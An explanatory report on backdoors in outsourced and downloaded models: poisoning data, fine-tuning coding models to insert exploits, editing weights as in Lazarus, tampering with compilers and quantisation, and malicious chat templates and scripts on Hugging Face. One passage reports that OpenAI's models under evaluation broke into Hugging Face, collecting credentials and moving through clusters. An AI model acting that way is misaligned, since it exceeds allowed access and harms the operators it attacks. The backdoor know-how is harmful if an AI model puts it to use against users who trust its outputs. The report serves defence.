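# Outsourced training and model integrity: what a client can check without retraining

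## The client, the supplier and the threat

In outsourced training, one party, the client, uses a machine-learning model that another party, the supplier, has trained. The supplier can be a cloud company that trains models to order, a firm that adapts an existing model, or someone who has posted a finished model online for anyone to download. Clients usually outsource because training is expensive. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) lists data, hardware, energy and expertise among the costs, and notes that only a few laboratories train the large general-purpose models on which many other organisations build.

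In this setting, a model has integrity if it is what an honest supplier would have delivered. A client with enough computing power could check this by training the model again and comparing the two. The clients considered here lack that computing power, so they have to judge the model from whatever else they have.

### What training produces

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers in it. The architecture fixes the form of the function: how many layers of computation there are, how large each one is and how they connect. The adjustable numbers are the weights, and together with the architecture they determine what the model does with any input. Training sets the weights. For a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, the training data consists of inputs xᵢ paired with correct labels zᵢ (photographs of road signs, say, each with the type of sign),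 and the training algorithm looks for weights Θ that keep the total error small:

Θ* = arg min Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ; Θ), zᵢ)

Here F(x; Θ) is the network's output for input x, and the loss L measures how far that output is from the correct label. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so the algorithm starts from random weights and adjusts them over many small steps, which make training expensive.

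The client keeps some labelled examples, called held-out data, from the supplier and tests the trained model on them. A network that had only memorised its training examples would do badly on this test.

Retraining, which means training a replacement from scratch, takes about as much computation as the original training. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model a little further on a small dataset, takes much less. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) reports that image networks of its day took weeks to train on many processors but could often be fine-tuned in a few hours on one.

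A backdoor is planted behaviour that stays hidden until an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a sticker in a photograph or a phrase in a prompt. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, adds in its glossary of attacks on machine learning that the trigger must be rare in normal use, or it would spoil the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. An attacker has to search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that fool even honestly trained models, but chooses a backdoor's trigger in advance and trains the model to respond to it.

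### Two ways to receive a bad model

*BadNets* sets out two cases. In the first, the client has a training dataset and has settled on an architecture. It sends both to the supplier and gets weights Θ′ back. It does not fully trust the supplier, so it measures the accuracy A of the delivered model on its held-out data D and accepts only if

A(F(·; Θ′), D) ≥ a*

where a* is a target accuracy. The target can come from the client's knowledge of the task, from the score of a simpler model that the client trained in-house, or from the contract.

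In the second case, the client downloads a trained model from a public repository and fine-tunes it for its own task, perhaps with different categories. It can test the model on private data or on the dataset published alongside it. The published dataset is a weaker test, because whoever uploaded the model may also have chosen that data. Language models have led to a mix of the two cases. In *Plato's Form* (2026), the attacker is a training provider who fine-tunes a base model and has full access to the pipeline and the dataset, which may be private.

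The malicious supplier has two aims. Write Θadv for the weights it returns and Θ* for the weights an honest supplier would have returned. The first aim is to pass the client's test:

A(F(·; Θadv), D) ≥ a*

The supplier has to manage this without seeing D. For the second aim, let P(x) equal 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 if it does not, and let l(x) be the label the attacker wants. Then

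for every x with P(x) = 1: label of F(x; Θadv) = l(x) ≠ label of F(x; Θ*)

Whenever the trigger is present, the model gives the attacker's answer instead of the one an honestly trained model would give. In a targeted attack, l is a specific label, such as "speed limit" for every stop sign with a sticker on it. In an untargeted attack, l can be any wrong label. When the client fine-tunes a downloaded model, both aims apply to the fine-tuned model, whose final weights the attacker never directly modifies.

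The trouble with the acceptance rule is that the two aims hardly conflict. Accuracy is an average over ordinary inputs, and the supplier picks a trigger that ordinary inputs do not contain. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that outsources a loan classifier. The bank can easily check accuracy on held-out applications, but that check will not reveal that changing the last few digits of the requested amount, in a pattern known only to the supplier, gets any loan approved.

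The supplier may do nearly anything to plant a backdoor. It can add mislabelled examples to the training data, change the settings of the algorithm or write weights in by hand. It cannot change the architecture, because the client specified it. This rules out the obvious design, which is to add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first. The supplier has to fit the trigger detector into the weights of the network the client ordered, so the client cannot find the backdoor by inspecting the model's structure, which matches the specification.

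Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) observe in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* that most research on defences assumes a weaker attacker, one who can add poisoned examples to the dataset but does not run the training. Some of those defences inspect the training data for poisoned examples. They do not help here because the client cannot be sure that the supplier trained on the dataset it shows.

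Suppliers can also cheat without planting anything. *VeriDL* (2021) considers a server that stops training early to save money, or that returns a half-trained model because of a software or network fault. The acceptance rule is better suited to this problem, because a model whose training stopped well short will usually score lower on ordinary inputs.

### The BadNets experiments

Gu and colleagues first tried the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Without the attack, their network, which had two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, reached 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was either a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner or a small pattern of bright pixels there. They had checked that this corner is dark in every clean image, so no held-out image could contain the trigger by accident. They then copied a random selection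 of training images, added the trigger to the copies, changed their labels and trained on the enlarged set.

Gu and colleagues built 90 versions of the single-pixel attack, one for every way of turning one digit into another. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some versions it fell slightly. The network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images. A second attack moved every digit up by one when the trigger was present and succeeded on more than 99% of images. Its error on clean images averaged 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the honestly trained network. They also found that backdoored images need to make up only a tenth of the training set.

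The next experiment used 8,612 US road-sign images in three classes (stop, speed-limit and warning signs) and a standard network for finding and labelling objects in a scene. The triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note, and the attack made the network label stop signs with these stickers as speed-limit signs.

| Network | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Attack success rate |
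|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The paper's summary reports a loss of less than 1% on clean images. That holds for the yellow square and the flower, but the bomb lowered accuracy by almost three points. On clean speed-limit signs, the bomb network's accuracy fell by twelve points, so a client who had set a target for each class would have had a better chance of refusing it. In a variant that assigned a random wrong label to any sign with a yellow square, accuracy was 86.4% on clean images and 1.3% on stickered signs, compared with 82.0% on stickered signs for the network without a backdoor. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a Post-it note stuck on it, and the backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

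In the last experiment, which followed the download case, a client adapted the backdoored US network to recognise five classes of Swedish signs. The client kept the convolutional layers, which pick out visual features, and trained the final layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. The adapted network scored 74.9% on clean images, compared with 72.7% for a network adapted from a clean US model, so the acceptance rule would have favoured the backdoored network. On images with the trigger sticker, the backdoored network's score dropped to 61.6%, while the clean network scored 70.2%.

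That effect is fairly modest, but the researchers found a way to enlarge it. They had noticed three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of the US network that became active only when the picture contained a trigger. An attacker could multiply the input weights of those neurons before publishing the model. Multiplying them by 20 lowered accuracy on triggered Swedish signs to 45.1%, about 25 points below the honestly trained network and consistent with the 25% average drop the paper reports. Accuracy on clean signs also fell noticeably, to 68.3%. Larger factors lowered both figures further.

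These networks are tiny by present standards, and a client who wanted a digit classifier today could train one. But *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) still describes the same situation, in which a victim has clean data and a chosen architecture but lacks the compute to train, and so outsources training to the attacker.

### What the client holds

How far a client can get beyond the acceptance rule depends on what the supplier has let it have.

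Some clients have only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs to a model on the supplier's machines and see the outputs. *STEP* (2026) describes a restrictive case for audio models, in which the client sees one predicted label per query, with no confidence score, and cannot fine-tune or alter the model. The client can still choose its test inputs carefully and monitor or filter inputs and outputs.

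A client that has the architecture and weights has white-box access. According to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), this lets the client fine-tune the model, read its activations (the intermediate values inside the network), and compute gradients, which show how the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) calls anyone with this access a "model recipient", and most people who download a model are in this position.

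The best-placed client also has the supplier's records, which include the training data, the code, the settings and perhaps the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals during training). *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts records as part of white-box access, because its typical white-box investigator is the model's owner. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* treats them separately as "outside-the-box" access. This division is more useful to a client, since a supplier can easily hand over the weights and keep the records. The weights are what the client will run, whereas the records are the supplier's own account of how it made them, and a dishonest supplier can fabricate records of an honest training run that never took place.

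*SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, assumes in every threat model it considers that the defender has clean held-out data, meaning examples not used in training. A client who commissions the training can set some aside beforehand, but one who downloads a general-purpose model may first have to collect and label them.

### Renting compute and buying expertise

A supplier that only rents out compute carries out the client's instructions. In the setting that Jia and colleagues study, the client provides the training set, procedure, architecture and settings, and the server only has to run them. Whether the resulting weights are the ones those instructions produce is then a factual question, at least up to the small random differences between honest runs. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) defines verifiable training the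 same way, as certifying that the supplier ran the declared procedure on the committed data with the agreed settings. Data is "committed" once someone has published a cryptographic fingerprint of it, so that nobody can swap it later unnoticed.

This check is much weaker if the supplier also chooses the data and the method. Suppose a firm promises the bank a good loan classifier and includes poisoned examples in the training data it assembles. The firm can follow its stated procedure exactly and prove that it did, but the model will still have a backdoor because the poisoned data was part of the procedure. To catch this, the bank would have to judge whether the procedure is sound, which takes the expertise it was paying the firm for. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own proposal for verified training. The proposal covers "pure computation outsourcing", and they leave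 open the case of a supplier who provides expertise, which they call "considerably harder". Nearly every downloaded model belongs to the harder case, because the uploader made all the choices before the client was involved.

Many contracts fall somewhere between. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), guidance that New Zealand's NCSC issued jointly with cyber-security agencies in the United States, Britain, Japan and elsewhere, includes organisations that outsource an entire system and provide only the training data. Such a client can vouch only for the data. A client that specifies everything has to include the random numbers used in training, which set the starting weights among other things. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for certain kinds of model, a supplier who controls only those numbers can plant a backdoor.

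### What the missing compute rules out

A client that cannot retrain has no clean copy of the model to compare with the delivered one. Every comparison in the BadNets results relies on a clean network that the researchers trained themselves. A client that receives the bomb network sees only its 87.1% accuracy and cannot tell whether that is three points low or as good as the task allows. The client can use the target accuracy a* as a substitute for the clean copy, but a target taken from a simpler in-house model is probably loose. Sometimes the client can find a reference model from the same family that it knows to be clean, but that model will also differ from the delivered one for reasons unrelated to tampering.

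More access does not solve this. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) ranks kinds of access by how close they bring an auditor to reproducing a system from scratch, "putting resource constraints aside". But a lack of resources is this client's whole problem, so it could have every record of the training run and still be unable to repeat it.

A client without ample compute also can't cheaply discard a model it doubts and train another. To act on a suspicion, it must either pay roughly the original cost of training again or go to a second supplier, about whom the same doubts arise.

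The client can still run the model, train something small and, if it has the weights, usually fine-tune the model. It can also have others redo some of the computation. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) proposes an outside auditor that repeats the training on its own machines when the client suspects foul play. Jia and colleagues have the client send selected stretches of the training to several cloud companies and compare the results, assuming that some of the companies are honest and that the dishonest ones do not collude.

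## How a supplier can alter a model, and what that costs

Rerunning part of the training will expose edits made to the weights after the original training, because the rerun will produce different weights. But if the training data was poisoned, as in the bank's case, the rerun will only reproduce the backdoor. A client choosing a check therefore needs to know at what stage someone could have tampered with the model.

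The process can be written as

Θ₀ = T(S, r)

Θ′ = Θ₀ + Δ

output = F(x; q(Θ′))

The supplier runs a training procedure T on a training set S, using random numbers r, and gets the weights Θ₀. It can then edit them by Δ, which is zero if the supplier is honest. Before the model is used, someone often converts the weights (q), for instance by rounding them to save memory. The client then runs the model through the architecture F, which in practice is software. A dishonest supplier can tamper with any of these. Tests of the finished model's behaviour cover them all at once, because they measure only outputs, but inspecting the dataset covers only S.

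### Training data

Poisoning means adding training examples that teach the model the planted behaviour. In the BadNets digit experiments, backdoored images made up about a tenth of the training set. Large language models are trained on hundreds of billions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and an outsider could not supply a tenth of that. Earlier studies of language models assumed a smaller share, such as 0.1%, but even that becomes an enormous amount of text as datasets grow.

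Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the poisoned share of the training data matters. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights), using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

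They measured gibberish by perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is

exp( −(1/n) Σₖ log p(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁) )

where p is the probability of each token given the ones before it. Improbable text has high perplexity. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, models of all four sizes ended training with increases above 200. With 100 documents the attack failed. The largest model had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the same 250 documents were enough for both. Those documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

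Souly and colleagues also ran experiments that needed less compute, using a 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open models with published intermediate checkpoints. They resumed its training from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. Phrases similar to the trigger rarely activated the backdoor. Further training on clean data slowly weakened it.

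The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. With the number of poisoned examples held fixed, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack success rate. They got similar results with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

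Planting a backdoor may not always take as few as 250 documents. The from-scratch experiments tested only backdoors that made the model produce gibberish, and the Pythia experiments tested only backdoors that made it switch languages. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour, such as an agent acting maliciously in particular situations, would need more poisoned examples. They also did not test whether backdoors planted this early survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says in its summary that the trend may not continue in larger models, and that earlier work found it harder to make models write vulnerable code or bypass their safety training than to make them produce gibberish.

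The result also matters less for a malicious supplier than for an outsider. According to Anthropic, an outsider's main difficulty is getting any chosen document into the training set. The supplier doesn't have that problem and can add 250 poisoned documents or 250,000. But the finding means that an honest supplier can unknowingly deliver a backdoored model if a stranger has planted documents on the websites it collects text from. A client who inspects the full dataset may be looking for 420,000 poisoned tokens among 260 billion.

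### Fine-tuning data and coding agents

An attacker can avoid the cost of the original training by starting from someone else's finished model. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, tried this in 2026. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports, citing The Register, that she first fine-tuned a model to swap JavaScript coding conventions even when the user told it not to. She then trained in a backdoor, and after ten poisoned examples the model reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The process cost under $100 and took about an hour.

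The figures of ten and 250 are not directly comparable, because Paxton-Fear was adjusting a model that could already write code, while Souly and colleagues were training models from scratch on billions of tokens of other text. The Digital Trends account also gives no attack success rate. It reports that larger models were easier to compromise, which fits an earlier study that Souly and colleagues cite.

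In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada fine-tuned a backdoor into each of five open models with different architectures, so that the model would insert malicious code when it worked on particular software projects. The models otherwise behaved normally. He used a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that an attacker can train without changing the original ones.

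The trigger can be more sophisticated than a fixed phrase. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes a backdoor that activates when the session looks like the work of a privileged administrator. A client's held-out data is unlikely to include such sessions unless the client deliberately writes tests for them.

These attacks are more dangerous when the model runs a coding agent, software that lets the model execute commands as well as write them. An ordinary code-writing model needs a person or another program to run its bad code, but an agent can run it immediately. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead an agent to run an attacker's code.

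### The training procedure and its random numbers

A supplier who controls the training software can plant a behaviour in the model without altering the dataset. The software can create poisoned examples while it runs and discard them afterwards, or it can add a term to the loss that rewards the planted behaviour. The client could then read every file in the dataset and find nothing wrong. The supplier also decides the order of the examples, the size of each training step and which weights the training can change.

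*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* gives an example of the last choice. Its author trained "BadSeek", a backdoored version of the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, by slightly modifying the first of its decoder layers, the stacked blocks that process the text one after another. Someone with a copy of the original model can subtract its weights from BadSeek's and see that they differ. The author plotted the difference for a model trained to insert a particular string into its code, to show that nobody could tell from the plot what the change does.

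The way a supplier feeds in poisoned data can also affect how long a backdoor lasts. In the Pythia experiments, Souly and colleagues varied how many poisoned examples went into each batch (the group of examples used for one training step) and how often such batches came up. The resulting backdoors all worked almost perfectly at first but faded at different rates under further clean training. With only three cases to compare, the researchers declined to say which arrangement makes a backdoor last longest, but a supplier can try several and keep the one that works best.

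The random numbers are the least conspicuous part of the training procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for certain kinds of model, a supplier can insert a backdoor by tampering with them alone.

### Direct edits to finished weights

A supplier can also train a model honestly and change its weights afterwards. The BadNets researchers multiplied some of their network's weights to strengthen a backdoor that poisoned data had already planted. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) planted the whole backdoor by changing weights directly, without poisoned data. Their attack success rate stayed above 96% across four datasets and four network architectures.

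A client could therefore establish that every training example was sound, and that the supplier trained on exactly those examples, and still receive a backdoored model if the check stopped at Θ₀ and the supplier delivered Θ₀ + Δ. Direct editing also gives the attacker finer control than poisoning, in which the training algorithm determines how the network stores the backdoor. An attacker who edits the weights can arrange them to avoid whatever a detector tests for. Hong and colleagues report that their backdoors evaded many defences designed to detect or remove them.

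*Lazare, veni foras* (2026), a paper from Microsoft Research, applies the idea to language-model agents. Its method, called Lazarus, relies on neurons that are almost always inactive. In one of these models, a layer of neurons updates the model's internal state h roughly as follows:

h′ = h + Σᵢ aᵢ(h) vᵢ

Here aᵢ(h) is how strongly neuron i responds to the current state, and vᵢ is what it adds in response. If aᵢ(h) is close to zero on nearly all ordinary text, an attacker can replace what the neuron responds to and what it adds with little effect on ordinary outputs. Lazarus makes such neurons respond to the trigger and push the model towards chosen tokens, and several of them together can make it output a command.

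In Microsoft's demonstration, the arrival of the year 2027 would trigger the agent to download and run the attacker's code. The attack changed fewer than ten neurons. According to the Russian-language article *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), about 50 examples are enough to train a simple classifier that tells triggered requests from ordinary ones, and the attacker needs only the computing power to run the model and permission to alter its stored weights. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) notes that a compromised account or storage system would also provide that permission, so an attacker could alter even an honest supplier's model after training.

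The expertise may also be getting easier to obtain. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes a Microsoft blog post in which the researchers say that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.5, "discovered most of this threat autonomously".

An edit like this leaves a trace, because Lazarus makes large changes to a few groups of weights, while ordinary fine-tuning changes a great many weights slightly. Microsoft says that advanced AI agents can spot such anomalies when asked to look, but that reliable detection requires the original weights for comparison. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, objected in ITPro that Microsoft had published no detection or false-positive rates, and that finding experimental edits doesn't show that the method would work against an attacker who designs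 edits to evade it. A client can usually get the original weights of a public model, but not those of a model it commissioned, because the supplier holds the only copy of Θ₀.

### Architecture and code

Unlike a client who orders a model to specification, one who downloads a model usually accepts the uploader's architecture, and sometimes the code that implements it. An attacker could write a trigger detector into that code and leave the weights clean. Replacing the weights wouldn't remove this backdoor, because the code would still contain it.

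Tampered code can also carry out some attacks better than tampered weights can. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, consider a client who fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own machines, partly to keep its data private. They show that compromised model code is enough to steal secrets from the fine-tuning data, such as passwords for online services, personal identifiers and financial records. Earlier attacks that used poisoned weights worked on ordinary language but failed on such secrets, which are rare in the data and look random. Model files can also carry malicious programs unrelated to the network.

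A supplier can also hide a backdoor through the compiler, the program that turns readable source code into machine instructions. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) recalls a 1984 lecture in which the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly inserted a backdoor into everything it compiled. Reviewing the source code would find nothing, because the backdoor wasn't there. The same could happen to a neural network, since suppliers often compile models to run faster on particular chips. Semgrep points out that a patient analyst can work out what a compiled program does, but nobody can yet do the same with a large model's weights.

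### Conversion after training

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. In its simplest form it rounds every weight w to the nearest multiple of some step s:

q(w) = s · round(w / s)

Rounding moves each weight by at most s/2, but it can move all of them at once, so the model the client runs differs slightly from the trained one. An attacker who knows the rounding rule in advance could look for weights that behave well at full precision and badly after rounding. A client who tested the full-precision model and deployed the rounded one would miss this. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them. It raises a similar problem, because a backdoor in just one of those models may carry over into the merged model.

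Whoever quantises a model can also tamper with it. Quantising takes far less computation than training, so a client with the original weights can often do it itself. In any case, the client should test the version it will run. A backdoor can also stay inactive until the client adapts the model to a task, like BadBone, which is described in Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026).

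### Costs and traces

Altering a model can cost an attacker little, even when the client lacks the computing power to train one. A hired trainer is already running the training at the client's expense, so adding poisoned examples costs it almost nothing. Someone who alters a published model pays for some fine-tuning or, in the case of Lazarus, only for running the model.

There is little sign so far that attackers are exploiting this. Semgrep wrote in July 2026 that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model, and Microsoft says it has not seen attackers use Lazarus. This is somewhat reassuring, but Semgrep also argues that the tools for detecting such tampering are unreliable. If so, successful attacks could easily have gone unnoticed.

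The blog post *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, on the site flyingpenguin, replies that a hostile fine-tune produces a new file with a new hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. Clients who accept only the file with the original publisher's hash are therefore protected from a stranger who uploads an altered copy. This check doesn't help if the original publisher is the attacker, because the hash then matches the backdoored file.

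In the table, a dash means that the works discussed here give no cost.

| Entry point | What the attacker must control | Reported cost | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training data | Some of the documents or labels | 250 documents for a gibberish backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters (Souly and colleagues) | Poisoned examples, if the client sees the real dataset |
| Fine-tuning data | A finished model and the examples used to adapt it | Ten examples, under $100, about an hour (Paxton-Fear); one day (Chaos Labs) | Poisoned examples, if kept; a new file hash; weight changes relative to the original model |
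| Training procedure and random numbers | The training software or its settings | – | A mismatch with an honest rerun of the agreed procedure; possibly nothing in the dataset |
| Finished weights | Permission to alter the stored weights | Enough computing power to run the model; fewer than ten neurons changed (Lazarus) | Weights that the recorded training does not produce; for Lazarus, large changes to a few groups of weights |
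| Architecture or compiled code | The software that defines or runs the model | – | Extra operations in the code or compiled program; the weights may be clean |
| Quantisation or merging | The conversion, or the weights that go into it | – | Different behaviour before and after conversion; a mismatch if the client repeats an altered conversion |

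## Checking where the files came from and what they contain

Checks on the files themselves take almost no computing power. They can reveal that someone swapped or altered a model after its publisher released it, and they can detect ordinary malware packed in with the weights. They cannot detect a backdoor that the publisher trained into the model.

### The publisher

Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, under almost any name. The client should therefore confirm that the account belongs to the intended publisher, preferably by following a link from the publisher's own website.

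HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. Its description copied OpenAI's almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation, but added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a security company, thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names in two predictable patterns. Hugging Face has since removed the repository.

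The script contained a function that fetched a command from a public web page and ran it, although its name suggested that it verified the files' checksums. The attacker could change that command at any time without touching the repository, so a client could confirm that every file was unchanged since its last review and still run a new command.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function H turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The usual choice, SHA-256, gives 256 bits. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The client computes the hash of the file f it received and compares it with the hash h that the publisher announced:

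H(f) = h

If the downloaded file's hash matches the published hash h, the client has the file that the publisher hashed. But the client also needs a trustworthy copy of h. If h comes from the same web page as the download, anyone who takes over the page can replace both.

Hugging Face had a serious break-in in July 2026. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes how the intruder collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters. OpenAI later identified the intruder as its own models under evaluation. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had modified public models.

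A digital signature protects against this kind of intruder. The publisher keeps a private key sk, gives out a matching public key pk, and signs the hash:

s = Sign(sk, h)

Anyone can then run Verify(pk, H(f), s), which succeeds only if the holder of the private key sk signed that hash. An intruder on the download site can replace the file and the displayed hash but cannot produce a valid signature without sk. A successful check therefore shows that the file has not changed since the key holder signed it.

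The client also has to know whose key made the signature. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a system that ties signatures to online accounts. The client enters the identity it expects and the login provider that vouches for it, and the software checks the signature against both. Some signing tools also accept self-signed certificates, but an impostor can easily make one, so they are useful only if the client got the certificate from the publisher securely.

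A model usually arrives as several files, and the signature should cover all of them. A client that verifies only the weights could still load an altered configuration file or script.

### The exact version

A Hugging Face repository can change after the client reviews it, and loading software normally fetches the latest version. The client should "pin" the reviewed version by giving the software that version's identifier.

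Some models come with their own Python code. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for loading image, video and audio generators, should refuse to run that code unless the client turns on an option called trust_remote_code. Before version 0.38.0, the library checked for such code while downloading the model but not when loading it afterward, so the code could run even if the client had left the option off.

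Zaban and Shani, who work for the security company Zafran, found two ways to exploit this. One uses a short gap during the download. The library fetched and checked the configuration file, then fetched the other files in a separate request, and each request took the newest version at that moment. If the attacker changed the configuration between the two requests, the library ran code it had not checked. The gap lasted about 0.3 seconds in Zafran's tests, too short to hit a particular victim reliably. But the owner of a popular repository could repeatedly alter and restore the configuration until some of the changes occurred during a client's gap. With 100,000 first-time downloads a day, evenly spread, about 1.2 would start every second, so the attacker would catch roughly one client for every three alterations. Pinning prevents this, because both requests then fetch the same version.

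Pinning does not prevent the other attack. When the client had not named any custom code, a bug made the library run a file called None.py if one existed. The safety check did not look for that file. An attacker could leave it in the repository permanently, including in the pinned version, and the model would still work normally.

OSV's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists three related bypasses. In one, the library skipped the download step, and the check along with it, when a client loaded a model from its own disk. A client who had saved the model first to inspect it therefore lost the protection. Version 0.38.0, released at the end of April 2026, moved the check to the point where the code loads. Zaban and Shani also reported a similar flaw in transformers, the company's library for text models. After a client had approved a model's code, some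 loading routines could fetch a newer version and run it with only a warning.

### File formats, bundled code and chat templates

Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that can run code while the file loads. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two malicious pickle files found by the security company ReversingLabs. Their uploader used an unusual compression format and broke the data just after the malicious instructions. Hugging Face's scanner reported an error at the break but did not flag the instructions, which would run before loading reached that point. The files apparently stayed online for more than eight months.

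The safetensors format avoids this problem because it stores only the weights and a description of their layout. A client can insist on this format, but should still look for scripts elsewhere in the repository. In autumn 2026, the security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories posing as small test versions of Qwen2, an open language model. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that the most popular one contained no model, only a script that installed cryptocurrency-mining software. That repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October. Victims had to turn on trust_remote_code themselves, so the attack needed no software flaw. Hugging Face's automatic scanners looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and did not recognise what the script would do.

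Language models also come with a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. It can add instructions that the user never sees. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* notes that anyone who reads a template can spot inserted conditions, such as a rule that applies only when the user types a certain phrase. The company counted about 2,600 models with distinct templates among more than 180,000 quantised models on Hugging Face in January 2026. The client should read the template in the downloaded file, because an attacker can make a repository display a clean one online, as Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warns.

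### The November 2026 scan

On 26 November 2026, a researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models. Düzgün (2026) published the results the next day in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. By then, the five models had 2,428 downloads. The number of users affected may be lower, because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. All five were in GGUF, a popular format for running language models on personal computers.

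Two of the GGUF files came from an account called Mir2k. A GGUF file lists where each tensor (block of weights) begins and ends, and loading software ignores anything after the last tensor. Mir2k had put a Windows program there that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. One copy of the program had about half a megabyte of filler after it, to defeat scanners that read only the end of a file, and the other copy was compressed.

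The hidden program needed a user to start it. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), Mir2k first uploaded the models with clean templates, then replaced the templates on 26 November. The new templates contained an instruction for the model to begin every reply with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. If the user copied and ran that line, it extracted the program from the model file and started it. Anyone who reviewed the template before 26 November and downloaded the latest version after that date would have received the altered template.

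The other three models, from an account called timdedid, targeted coding agents. When the user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script.

The researcher's tool checks templates and data after the last tensor but not the weights, so the scan would have passed a model whose only tampering was a backdoor in its weights. The tool can also rebuild a clean GGUF file, but it doesn't change the weights, so a backdoor in them would survive. The scan's result of five in 3.27 million therefore isn't an estimate of how many public models contain backdoors. It isn't a full count of malicious repositories either, since the Qwen2 fakes relied on Python scripts.

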